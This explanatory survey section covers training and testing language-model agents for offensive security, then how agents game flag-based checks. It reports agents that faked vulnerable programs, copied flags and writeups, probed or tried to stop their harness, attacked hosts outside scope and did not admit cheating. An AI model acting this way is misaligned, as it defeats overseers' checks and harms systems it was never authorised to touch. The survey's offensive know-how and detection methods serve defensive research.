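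The scripts did not catch every fake. When the team tried 554 flaws published between May and December 2025, the system reported 499 successes, but human reviewers rejected 187 of them. In 94 of the rejected tasks, an agent had written an imitation of the vulnerable program instead of installing the real one. The real program was unavailable for 42 of these, but in others an early agent had decided it was too complex to install, and later agents accepted that. Luo and colleagues report a verified success rate of 66.2%, which excludes flaws that nobody could have reproduced. The rate across all 554 flaws was 56% (312 successes). A stricter automated judge later agreed with human reviewers on all 500 cases in a follow-up test, so this kind of error may be avoidable.

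For training, Claude Opus 4.5 attempted more than 1,000 of the rebuilt tasks, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the recorded runs. This is supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. One version learned from about 3,000 runs on flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go, and another from about 4,000 runs that included 300 additional flaws. For comparison, a third learned from 4,000 runs on SETA, a collection of general terminal tasks. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

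| Model | LiveCVEBench (about 190 recent flaws) | PatchEval (212 older flaws) | Terminal-Bench (80 general tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Trained on SETA, 4,000 runs | 41 | 31 | 22 |
| Trained on CVE-Factory, 3,000 runs | 59 | 42 | 25 |
| Trained on CVE-Factory, 4,000 runs | 68 | 50 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 | 61 | 36 |

The paper's abstract gives two benchmark scores for "finetuned Qwen3-32B", but they come from different models. The model trained on 4,000 runs scored 35.8% on LiveCVEBench, and the one trained on 3,000 runs scored 31.3% on Terminal-Bench.

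The SETA comparison shows that much of the gain came from general practice at a terminal. Training on SETA's tasks helped the model fix 31 more vulnerabilities on LiveCVEBench, over half of the 58 it gained from the same number of CVE-Factory runs. Before training, the model took about 16 steps per task and submitted its repair without testing it. After training on CVE-Factory, it took about 58 steps, explored the code and ran tests, habits that are useful well beyond security.

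The training also improved results in programming languages it didn't cover. The model trained on 3,000 runs was trained on no PHP tasks, yet Luo and colleagues report an 867% improvement in PHP, which fits a rise from three solved tasks to 29. That would be more than half of its total gain on LiveCVEBench. In C, which was also missing from the runs, it went from no solved tasks to six. Qwen3-32B presumably knew both languages from its original training, so it probably learned a better way of working that it could apply to them.

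On Terminal-Bench, the model trained on 4,000 runs solved 13 more tasks than before, only four of them in the security category. The others included three debugging tasks and two about training models. The training therefore transferred to non-security work, but SETA's general tasks produced almost the same gain, 12 tasks.

A published flaw stays the same, unlike a freshly generated flag, and a model may have read about it. Luo and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested did worse on flaws published after the models' release. The researchers think familiarity with the software explains this better than memorised repairs do. In newer tasks, the models took longer to find the code they had to change.

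### CyberFactory: inputs that crash only the old version

CyberFactory, released in August, trains models to trigger flaws as well as repair them. The main task is to write a proof of concept, an input that makes a vulnerable program fail. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, keep two builds of each program, one from just before the developers fixed the flaw and one from just after. For an input x, the check is

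V(x) = 1 if x crashes the old build and does not crash the fixed build, and 0 otherwise.

An input that crashes both builds triggers a different fault and scores 0. The check is as mechanical as comparing two flags, but it does not require a secret string.

The flaws come from three sources. ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities, already supplies both builds. OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs with unusual inputs, records when a flaw appeared, and the team searches later versions of the program for the repair. Ordinary CVE entries require the most work because they often give only a range of affected versions. The team drops the ones that existing models can trigger directly. Dropping these easy cases suits imitation of a strong teacher but not online reinforcement learning, for which Muzsai and colleagues kept only easy challenges.

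The teacher was GLM 5.2, a large open model. It used a written "skill", a general procedure for inspecting a program, exploring possible inputs and validating the results, with no solutions to particular tasks. With the skill, the teacher succeeded in 46.5% of 15-minute attempts, up from 43.3% of one-hour attempts without it. That is about four times as many successful attempts per hour if attempts use their full time.

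Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on the agent runs that passed the checks (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) and on question-and-answer data. The resulting model, OpenAegis, works without the skill. On CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, its success rate with one hour per task was 58.1%, compared with 29.6% for the original model and 51.7% for Kimi K2.7, the best of the other models tested.

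Like the best models in Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, OpenAegis outperformed its teacher. Its runs show that it learned the procedure. It compiled programs with a memory-error detector 1,795 times across the test, compared with 155 for the original model, and submitted five or more candidate inputs in only 2% of attempts, down from 10.4%. Part of its score depends on the scaffold, which summarizes the record of an attempt once that record fills 90% of the model's context window. Without this step, OpenAegis scored 52.1%. It had trained with such summaries, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

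A more serious uncertainty is whether the training data included some of the test flaws. The training tasks and CyberGym both draw on OSS-Fuzz flaws, and the team describes building the tasks without mentioning any step to remove those used in CyberGym. Some of the 28.5-point gain could therefore come from training on test flaws. The team reports no scores for individual programming languages or for non-security work, and leaves rigorous tests of patching and question answering to future research.

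Both projects produced checks that could serve as verifiable rewards, but neither team used them for reinforcement learning. One obstacle is machine time. Each attempt can last up to an hour, so a GRPO group of eight could take eight machine-hours and still contain no successful attempt.

### An attacker and a defender trained together

A 2026 student project for Stanford's reinforcement-learning course CS224R used much shorter attempts and a small network of four containers, which acted as a company's web, name, file and database servers. Each container had weaknesses that let an outsider in and another that gave root privileges. The attacker and the defender were both language models that ran real commands, and the students trained them at the same time by online reinforcement learning with PPO.

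Each agent had a policy with two levels. At every step, a small network chose a machine and a type of tool. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, then wrote the command. The probability of the whole action combines the two:

log π(action) = log π(machine, tool) + Σ log π(each token of the command).

PPO adjusts both levels using the same result, so a successful login reinforces the choice of machine and the wording of the command. Separating these choices divides a very large set of possible actions into manageable decisions. But the upper level chose a machine again at every step and often switched, which interrupted attacks that needed several steps on the same target.

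The attacker's main reward depended on the furthest stage it had reached:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Scanning only | 0 |
| Passwords stolen | 0.5 |
| Commands run on a target | 1.5 |
| User flag captured | 3.5 |
| Root flag captured | 8.0 |

The attacker earned only the difference in value between stages. Going directly from stolen passwords to a user flag earned 3.0, and then gaining root privileges earned another 4.5, while stealing the same passwords again earned nothing. The defender received the negative of these rewards, plus credit for closing vulnerabilities, and lost reward if it took a required service offline.

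A language model also rated how promising the state of the network looked with a number Φ, and the agent received an extra reward proportional to γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. If γ is 1, these terms add up to the final Φ minus the initial one, so an agent can't gain extra reward by moving back and forth between two states.

The students chose this design after simpler bonuses failed. When they increased the reward for valid commands, the attacker repeated port scans. The arithmetic of Pentest-R1's rewards suggests the same weakness. When they gave a separate bonus for stolen passwords, the attacker stole passwords and then stopped. Removing that bonus made passwords valuable mainly as a way into other machines.

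| Share of attempts that reached each stage | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords stolen | 5% | 71% |
| Commands run on a target | 5% | 21% |
| User flag | 2% | 21% |
| Root flag | 0% | 3% |

The increase in password theft is too large to be luck, but the results for later stages rest on very few successes. The percentages are consistent with a total of only about 34 attempts, of which seven captured a user flag and one of those seven also captured a root flag. The attacker captured the root flag in the fourth of about 16 training updates and never did so again. All the figures come from a single training run on the network the agents practised in, so they do not show whether the attacker could break into a different one.

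The trained attacker captured more flags than the untrained one but had a lower average reward. It attempted logins and privilege escalation, which often failed and lost it points, while the untrained attacker mostly ran safe scans. Average reward was a poor measure of skill, as it was in unix-ctf.

The defender learned to write valid commands more often, with their share rising from 51% to 76%. It deleted vulnerable web pages, turned off anonymous file access and corrected file permissions. Within a single attempt, however, it tended to repeat one reliable fix and covered no more types of weakness than the untrained defender. In one published attempt, it deleted web scripts while the attacker stole passwords from the database and used one to log in to the web server, a route that didn't involve those scripts.

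Because both agents were changing, the attacker's 21% reflects its skill and the defender's weakness. Testing each trained agent against a fixed opponent would separate these two effects.

### Trident: training against a fixed defender

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker in two network simulators, CyberWheel and the CAGE 4 scenario of CybORG. As in the older research, exploiting a service in these simulators is a single action. The defenders were neural networks already trained by reinforcement learning, and they stayed frozen while the attacker trained.

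A seven-billion-parameter planner reads a summary of an earlier attack and writes an attack strategy, which a second model turns into a Python program. The program then plays the entire episode, which lasts 500 steps in CAGE 4. Training updates only the planner, using GRPO to compare eight strategies written from the same summary. Each strategy receives one score, so training doesn't have to assign credit to individual steps. In CAGE 4, the program changes only three parts of the simulator's built-in attacker, including which machines it prioritises, and the simulator handles the rest.

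The reward is computed from the simulator's event log. In CAGE 4, the planner receives 0.3 each time the attacker gains root access, 0.2 for disrupting a service, 0.1 for user access and 0.05 for a successful scan. It loses 0.1 for a failed exploit and 0.05 for an invalid action. For example, 10 root accesses, 20 disruptions and 30 failed exploits would score 3 + 4 − 3 = 4, plus a small efficiency bonus. A program that cannot run scores −5. This reward is verifiable without a flag and much denser than a single reward of 1 at the end.

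Masukawa and colleagues measure success by the defender's own score, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Defender | Built-in attacker | Untrained planner | PPO attacker | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, graph network | −202 | −499 | −311 | −2,084 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (HMARL3) | −133 | −598 | −272 | −850 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (HMARL4) | −941 | −1,701 | −315 | −2,242 |
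| CAGE 4, independent agents | −171 | −436 | −262 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel | 4,575 | 2,108 | −66 | 36 |

The paper's headline figure is an average 628% loss for the CAGE 4 defenders. Each loss is the drop in a defender's score divided by its score against the built-in attacker, so the percentages are largest where that score was close to zero. The untrained planner already caused an average loss of 183%, though this average excludes programs that crashed, while the trained planner's includes them. Training therefore made a large difference, but the language model and its scaffold were stronger than the built-in attacker even before training.

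The PPO attacker is a conventional neural network without a language model. It did slightly better than the trained planner in CyberWheel but much worse in CAGE 4, where it did worse than even the built-in attacker against one defender. The language model's advantage depends on the simulator.

Some of the learned tactics make sense outside a simulator. In CyberWheel, for example, the attacker gave up on a machine after repeated failures because it might be a decoy. But the team trained a separate planner for each defender and tested it against that same defender. The results show how well an attacker can adapt to an opponent that never changes. The experiments did not test whether the attacker can carry out its actions at a real shell.

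### RangeFactory: joining single flaws into networks

Few teams have trained language models in realistic networks, partly because such networks are scarce. Experts have usually designed each range by hand. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in August, automatically joins existing single-flaw environments, some of them from CVE-Factory, into networks.

Two flaws that work separately may not work in sequence. If the first only lets an attacker read files, it cannot support a second attack that requires running commands. Even when the two fit, a firewall may block a connection that the second attack needs. RangeFactory deals with these problems in three stages:

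1. Agents attack each flaw in isolation and record what access it requires and what it provides. This worked for 239 of 257 candidates.
2. A program places three compatible flaws in a network with three layers, so that each machine opens the way to the next. It examined 23,789 combinations and kept 1,840.
3. An agent with instructions for each attack tries to complete the whole path. It succeeded in 1,148 networks.

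Every vulnerable machine has a hidden objective, which a separate checker uses to confirm that the agent has compromised the machine. The 1,148 networks contain 287 attack paths, each in four versions with about 7 to 50 visible machines.

The third stage is essential. In a test with 200 combinations, 190 networks started correctly, but the agent could complete the path in only 120. Checking only that every service was running would have accepted another 70 networks with no proven solution. Some rejected networks can be solved, since a stronger agent completed 12 of 150 that the first had failed. When the team combined flaws at random, the agent could complete a path in only 4% of the networks.

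Jiang and colleagues tested four general models on the networks, with one attempt per network and a limit of one hour. The models knew which flaws the target machines had but received no attack instructions:

| Model | Compromised the first machine | Compromised all three | Share of entries that led to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
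| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Of the runs that gained entry, 24.5% to 47.0% did not finish the path. All the models had a higher success rate per machine after entry than at entry, so the unfinished runs do not show that the later machines were harder. Kimi-K3 compromised the first machine in 73.8% of runs and, after each success, compromised the next about 87% of the time. Failures accumulate over a long path, and at 87% per machine an agent would complete ten further steps only about a quarter of the time. The time limit probably contributed too, since the median run with Kimi-K3 took 45 minutes.

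Kimi-K3 benefited more from knowing a network's flaws than from knowing its layout. It completed 15.4% of the networks when given only an entry address and an objective. A map raised this to 20.1%, and adding the services, flaws and necessary passwords raised it to 55.7%. The number of machines had a smaller effect. Its success rate fell from 60.8% on the smallest networks to 50.2% on the largest, which required 70% more tool calls.

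The hidden objectives could make reinforcement learning in these networks more practical, as several flags per container did in unix-ctf. Kimi-K3 completed the path in 15.1% of the recorded runs with the least information and reached at least one objective in 46.3%. If all networks were equally difficult, rewarding only completion would leave 27% of groups of eight attempts with no reward, while rewarding each objective would reduce that to under 1%.

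The team offers 5,541 recorded trajectories for future training, about half of them complete attacks, and labels the point at which each objective was achieved. It did not train a model on them or measure how much such training would help, and no other team appears to have published results from doing so. Access is restricted to research.

To test transfer fairly, anyone who does use the recordings will need to split them by flaw rather than by path. The 287 paths have 861 slots for flaws but use only 213 different flaws, so each flaw appears about four times on average. Holding out some paths for testing would still leave many of their flaws in the training data.

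### When the network fights back

The machines in RangeFactory's networks do not respond to an intruder. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added language-model defenders that change passwords, block connections and watch the logs while the attacker works. They trained neither side. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or the smaller alias2-mini.

In a network of 30 machines with no defender, the attacker captured 20 flags in an hour. It still captured 18 to 21 when a single defender protected one machine, but none when every machine had its own defender or one defender controlled them all.

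The zero is less impressive than it looks because the defenders set the machines' firewalls to reject incoming traffic by default, which made every server unreachable, even to legitimate users. The score counted only flags, so it could not distinguish protecting a service from shutting it down. If researchers trained defenders on such a score, the defenders would probably learn to disconnect everything. The Stanford project's penalty for taking services offline and CVE-Factory's functional test both guard against this.

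Two further exercises, with about 20 and 15 machines, counted compromised machines instead of flags. In the first, a model of a company network, the attacker compromised 11 machines in just over four hours when there was no defender. Against Claude, it compromised six in about 12 hours. Claude had changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, whose logs had recorded the new administrator passwords. Against alias2-mini, the attacker again compromised 11 machines. In the second exercise, it compromised 16 machines when there was no defender and none against either Claude or alias2-mini. With alias2-mini, however, the attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

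According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out the single defenders in the 30-machine network and alias2-mini's failure in the company network. In the two exercises without flags, the defenders had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and full documentation. Most configurations ran only once. The research team includes employees of Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini, and of the company that supplied the two exercises.

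Training against an active defender would make it harder for an attacker to memorise one route through a network, but it would also make the reward noisier. If the defender reacts quickly in one attempt and locks itself out in another, the difference in score may have little to do with the attacker. Larger groups or a frozen defender, as in Trident, would reduce this noise.

### What a general model can do without a defender

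The undefended runs by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measure how far a general-purpose model gets in a network without specific training on it. Claude Opus 4.6 received a starting point and objectives but no attack script, and when it paused, an operator sent only the message "continue". In both exercises without flags, it gained full control of the systems that manage user accounts. In the company network, it relied on default passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, and exploited no software flaws. The second exercise, which models two organisations, took about 48 hours over five sessions.

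Attacks on other networks were less successful. On MHBench, the open platform that supplied the 30-machine network, Claude captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) across eight networks, with one hour per network. In Dante, a commercial practice network of 15 machines, Claude's best verified result was 14 of 27 flags in about eight hours. As an attacker, alias2-mini captured no flags on MHBench and one in Dante.

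The two exercises without flags also simulated networks where malware from earlier intruders was still in place. None of these runs shows how much of Claude's ability, if any, came from training in a cyber range.

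## What a captured flag proves: shortcuts and environment exploits, 2026

Claude's best verified result on the Dante practice network was 14 of 27 flags, but the agent had captured 19, and a program that compared strings would have counted them all. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reviewed the agent's record afterwards, found that it had retrieved published writeups, and accepted only those 14 as legitimate.

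A shortcut solve is a correct flag obtained without carrying out the attack the challenge was meant to require. Four separate problems can make a score based on flags misleading:

- Exposed flags: the flag, or a copy of it, is somewhere the agent can read it without attacking anything.
- Remembered or looked-up solutions: the agent recalls the flag from its original training or finds a solution online.
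- Overlap between training and test: the model has trained on the test challenges or on close relatives of them.
- Interference: the agent tampers with the surrounding software, or satisfies the checker in a way its designers did not intend.

Overlap is the hardest to detect in the record of an attempt, because the agent may carry out the whole attack but already know which trick to use.

Evaluators had seen agents take shortcuts before 2026. In a December 2025 account for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman report that agents solved Cybench challenges using flags or walkthroughs found online in 0.3% of recorded runs. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws, 4.8% of runs succeeded because the agent overloaded the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Both rates are lower bounds. CAISI also found that agents had read a Cybench flag left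 in a configuration file by mistake. Every model it examined tried to guess Cybench flags, but none guessed correctly.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its own flag-based tests. Every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, by searching for solutions online, attacking machines outside the task or probing the test software for the answer. The rate of cheating did not clearly rise with capability, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train their models.

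### How CTF-ABACUS judges an attempt

Milner, Shao and colleagues built CTF-ABACUS to work out how an agent got each flag. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), they applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, CTFTiny and a Hack The Box collection. The attempts were made during testing, not training.

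The method has four steps:

1. Software arranges all the commands and outputs in order of time.
2. A language model labels each step with a technique and a phase of an attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a weakness.
3. Software finds where the flag first appears, which may be in the target's output, in an outside source or only in the agent's reasoning.
4. A language model looks for the first step that really attacks the target.

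An attempt counts as a genuine solve if the flag came from the target after an attack. If the target revealed the flag without an earlier attack, the flag counts as exposed. A flag from an outside source counts as looked up. When a flag appears only in the agent's reasoning, people read the record and decide whether the agent worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

Judging whether the agent attacked the target is the least certain step. The team had no reference solutions, so the judging model has to infer this from the depth of the agent's work. Two judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled every attempt separately to limit bias towards models from their own family.

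### Where 1,056 flags came from

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The paper's main results use the Claude judge, and its percentages and case numbers give these totals:

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target, after a demonstrated attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed on the target | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
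| Leaked by the run itself, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of flags that followed a demonstrated attack ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on CTFTiny. Not all the others were shortcuts. Human reviewers found that the agent had legitimately derived 115 of the 127 flags that appeared only in its reasoning, as a model might do by decoding a short cipher without running a program. The remaining 16.2% of all flags followed neither a demonstrated attack nor a legitimate derivation, and nearly nine in ten of those were exposed flags.

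Security researchers re-judged 92 of the attempts without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve verdicts and 86.7% of the exposed-flag verdicts. These figures fit a sample of one tenth of each class, with agreement on 72 of 77 genuine solves and 13 of 15 exposed flags. With only 15 cases, the true agreement rate for exposed flags could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. If the same disagreement rates held for all the flags and each disputed case moved to the other class, the share with a demonstrated attack would fall only from 73% to 70%.

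Some exposed flags may not be faults. In an easy challenge, the whole task can be to find a string in a file, and Milner and colleagues concede that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut in such cases. This may help explain why only 64% of the flags on InterCode-CTF, the high-school set, followed a demonstrated attack. In unix-ctf, where agents search for hidden data, an agent can succeed legitimately without an attack.

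Agents also took shortcuts when they could not reach their targets, as in both runs that the paper describes in detail. A DeepSeek model failed to download the program it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and wrote down the correct flag. Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to a Cybench server and found the organisers' published solution. Other targets may also have been unreachable, because the agents recovered flags in only 36% of Cybench runs, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly scored 93% elsewhere. The limit of $3 per attempt could also explain the low rate. If many targets were unreachable, the Cybench results are weaker evidence of how agents behave when an honest attack is possible.

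Removing badly built challenges would solve only part of the problem. Agents recovered flags from 196 challenges, and on 40% of these, some models demonstrated an attack while others did not. Even after the team gave credit for derived flags, a third still had mixed results. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models.

The team also tried a simpler way to find shortcuts, a detector that located the command that first produced the flag and classified it by keywords. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy of its alarms with the share of cases it catches, was 0.28 out of 1. It raised an alarm on 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the flags that followed an attack, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. The same command, such as a search for readable text in a program, can be part of a sound analysis in one attempt and reveal an exposed flag in another, so a judge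 needs to know what came before it to tell these cases apart.

### Reused challenges and live competitions

CTF-ABACUS can detect when an agent remembers a flag, but not when it remembers how to solve the challenge. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) addressed that problem by entering agents in five live competitions in 2025, before solutions became public. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. All the agents shared one team account. Software kept a separate record for each agent and sent the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents had little effect on the competition.

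With up to three attempts per challenge, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of 180 older ones from NYU CTF Bench. All three models are now old, so the gap is more informative than either score. Many of the NYU challenges had public writeups before the models' training data ended.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this contamination from that of a difference in difficulty. CTFtime ratings suggest that the two sets are broadly comparable, but the ratings apply to whole competitions rather than to individual challenges. One of the five live events was SekaiCTF, a source of Cybench's professional-level challenges, while NYU CTF Bench comes from a student competition. Harder challenges in the live events could therefore account for much of the gap.

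In another test, Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" about the challenge. The number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They interpret this as further evidence of contamination, but some of the drop could be chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge.

Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and had it begin each challenge with a search, as human players often do. Across three models with 180 NYU CTF Bench tasks each, the number of solved tasks rose from 68 (12.6%) to 130 (24.1%). The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a writeup in the other eight. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the answers.

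If each of the 71 cases produced a solved task, the agent solved only 59 tasks without cheating, fewer than it had solved without web search. Copying could therefore account for the entire gain from web search, although the agent would presumably have solved some of the 71 anyway. Milner and colleagues found far fewer looked-up flags, eight in 1,435 attempts, when they tested the same scaffold in its default form, which has no initial search step.

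### What a shortcut does in training

A shortcut in a test gives a model credit it has not earned. In training, it also makes the model more likely to take the shortcut again. CTF platforms are now used for both testing and reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* observes, so a fault in one environment can affect both.

Milner and colleagues raise this problem for CTF-Dojo, where Zhuo and colleagues selected 486 training runs because they captured the flag. If 16.2% of those flags lacked support, the same share as in the tests, about 79 of the runs would teach the student model to find a flag without solving the challenge. The real number could be much higher or lower, because CTF-Dojo used different models and challenges, along with redacted writeups and randomised environments.

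Online reinforcement learning can amplify a shortcut that starts out rare. Suppose a legitimate attack succeeds in 1% of attempts at a challenge and the agent finds an exposed flag in another 5%. Five of every six captures then come from the exposed flag. GRPO gives the only capture in a group of eight attempts an advantage of +2.65 however the agent got it, so most of the reinforcement goes to looking for exposed flags.

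As more attempts use the shortcut, captures become more common and GRPO gives each one less weight, including those from real attacks. Once all eight attempts read the exposed flag, the agent learns nothing more from that challenge. A reward for speed, such as the round bonus in the privilege-escalation experiments, could make the problem worse because reading a file is usually quicker than carrying out an attack.

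Broken challenges can be especially harmful because no legitimate attack can succeed, so any reward has to come from a shortcut. AISI describes a particularly persistent attempt to cheat on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. In GRPO training, a broken challenge does no harm if every attempt fails, but a single successful shortcut would be strongly reinforced.

### Evidence from training runs

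In training runs on coding tasks, agents have taken shortcuts and earned rewards for them. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that, in both training and testing, agents recovered existing solutions from a project's version history or from leftover copies of its code.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. In one audit of software-repair tasks, the model downloaded the project's code or the published fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and accounted for 87% of the total reward. The team had already closed one shortcut by removing the fixes from the project histories, but the model then used the internet instead.

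The evidence from flags is more limited. In one capture-the-flag environment, agents probed the platform in 23 of 146 sessions (16%). Across all the environments, the probes included attempts to stop or inspect the software that ran the agents' commands. These attempts ended the agents' own sessions, and the team found no case in which an agent obtained credentials.

This shows interference during reinforcement learning, but not that an agent captured a flag by interfering. The rate for an individual agent may be lower than 16%, because up to nine agents worked together in a session. To find out whether training made probing more common, the team would have to compare early and late sessions on the same challenges instead of relying on a single count.

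Interference and technical faults can also produce false failures. Zarov and colleagues repaired failures that ended sessions early in 49 environments. Training software can drop or repeat a session it detects as lost, but if the environment returns a score of 0, the algorithm treats it as a real result. The team warns that these false zeros are not random. For example, if a thorough search overloads the machine more often than a superficial one, training will discourage thorough searches, even when they would have found the flag.

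Deliberate probing needs different treatment, because an agent that tries to shut down the software around it loses nothing if the system discards the attempt. A score of 0 is reasonable for such attempts, so the training software has to distinguish crashes caused by probing from those caused by faults or legitimate work.

Learning shortcuts may cause problems beyond poor hacking skills. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which shortcuts learned in coding environments led to broader misbehaviour, including sabotage. That study did not use flags, but a model rewarded for attacking the checker could plausibly develop similar misbehaviour.

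### Fresh flags and isolation

The common defences address different problems:

| Defence | Exposed flag | Remembered or looked-up solution | Overlap with tests | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flag for every attempt | No | Stops copied flags, not copied methods | Stops memorised flags only | No |
| Limited network access | No | Stops look-ups only | No | Reduces what the agent can reach |
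| Separate agent, target and checker | Partly | No | No | Yes, if the separation holds |
| Review of trajectories | Yes | Often | Rarely | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the record |

New flags are easy to create for challenges with a server, as in CTF-Dojo, but if the flag is part of an encrypted message or a compiled program, software has to rebuild the challenge for each new flag. New flags also provide a simple test for memory, because an agent that submits the flag from the original competition has probably remembered it or looked it up.

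Flags are harder to isolate from the agent than the answers to coding tasks. Zarov and colleagues keep reference answers outside the agent's environment and add hidden tests only when the agent submits. A flag usually has to be on the target from the start, because the agent is supposed to reach it by attacking. Designers can still put the agent on a separate machine, as in CTF-Dojo, and keep the checker out of the agent's reach.

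A range with several agents needs further boundaries. In experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, attackers that could not reach their intended targets turned to the platform hosting the range and to the defender's machine. One attacker read the defender's instructions, which included passwords, on a computer the two agents shared. The team concluded that agents need explicit limits on what they may attack, as human penetration testers do.

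Blocking internet access stops agents from looking up solutions, but it also stops them from searching for techniques and downloading tools, as people normally do in this work. Zarov and colleagues instead built rules that allow or refuse particular sites and requests. The rules have to fit each task, because a site that supplies necessary software may also hold the solution. In 2026, Anthropic and AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted on real systems outside the intended targets. This happened in tests with internet access, not in training.

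### Searching for leaks before training

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that searches coding environments for shortcuts before training begins. The developers gave it examples from earlier experiments and let it look for new ones, then removed the leaks it found and ran it again. The agent found many routes that they had not seen during training, and it kept finding more in later rounds. They stopped when it could no longer exploit any of the environments.

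The same approach should work for exposed flags, which made up most of the unsupported captures in the CTF-ABACUS study. An agent could try to find each flag without attacking the target. A reviewer would need to know the intended solution to judge the result. This is easier for generated tasks with reference solutions, such as those used to train PrivEsc-LLM 4B, than for old competition challenges. The search would require many additional agent runs for each environment, and a failed search wouldn't prove that no leak remains.

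*Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes a fixed test for every new task. Two legitimate solutions must score 1, and a set of scripted cheats must score 0. A separate program that the agent cannot reach signs a record of each action, so the reward does not depend on evidence the agent could alter. unix-ctf uses a much simpler check of this kind, which searches the disk for the plain text of each flag. Scripted cheats catch only the shortcuts someone has thought of, but they are easy to rerun whenever the environment changes, unlike a new search for shortcuts by an agent.

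These precautions can also reject honest work. Zarov and colleagues had to correct false alarms or hidden results in 23 environments. They recommend testing a new restriction against real attempts before letting it block anything.

### Auditing attempts during training

New shortcuts can appear as the model changes, so checks before training are not enough. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) combines cleaned environments and restrictions on commands with audits of the recorded attempts. Zarov and colleagues audited their runs every one to three days, with 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round, and made 305 fixes in 114 collections of environment code.

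One of their checks looks for many sessions with exactly the same score, which can reveal a constant answer that earns easy points. This check would help little with flags, because every success scores 1. They also reconstructed the best submissions and examined what the programs did. The equivalent for flags is to read the steps that led to each capture.

People can't check every attempt in a large project by hand. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI reports that reviewing its test records manually was infeasible, so it used language models to help. Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

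The amount of review needed to catch shortcuts depends on the training method. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a team can review the successful runs once, before training. Online reinforcement learning produces new attempts throughout training, about 25,000 per step in *MiMo-V2.6*. *MiMo-V2.6* uses a language model to compare groups of attempts at coding tasks, and sets the reward to 0 if that model confirms that an agent used a leaked or external answer.

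Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout that run. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes any cheating the grader missed, and 2% of the 25,000 attempts in each step would still be 500. Grading took 12.7% of the computing cost of the larger model's reinforcement learning, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million. This included judging quality, so checking for cheating alone cost less.

A language-model judge makes the reward less objective, and its mistakes enter the training signal. If a team denied the reward for every flag that appeared only in reasoning, it would reject the 115 legitimate derivations in the CTF-ABACUS study to catch at most 12 other cases. A person could review unclear attempts instead, but only if there were few of them. The team could also leave those attempts out of the update, which would lose some useful successes but would not teach the model that they were failures.

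### Rewards tied to the intended flaw

For its cybersecurity tasks, which made up 4% of the reinforcement-learning mix, *MiMo-V2.6* rewards the agent for crashing a program through a specific flaw instead of capturing a flag. The checker compares the type and location of the crash with a report of the intended flaw. Other crashes earn no reward, so the reward is closer to the skill being trained than one based on matching a flag string.

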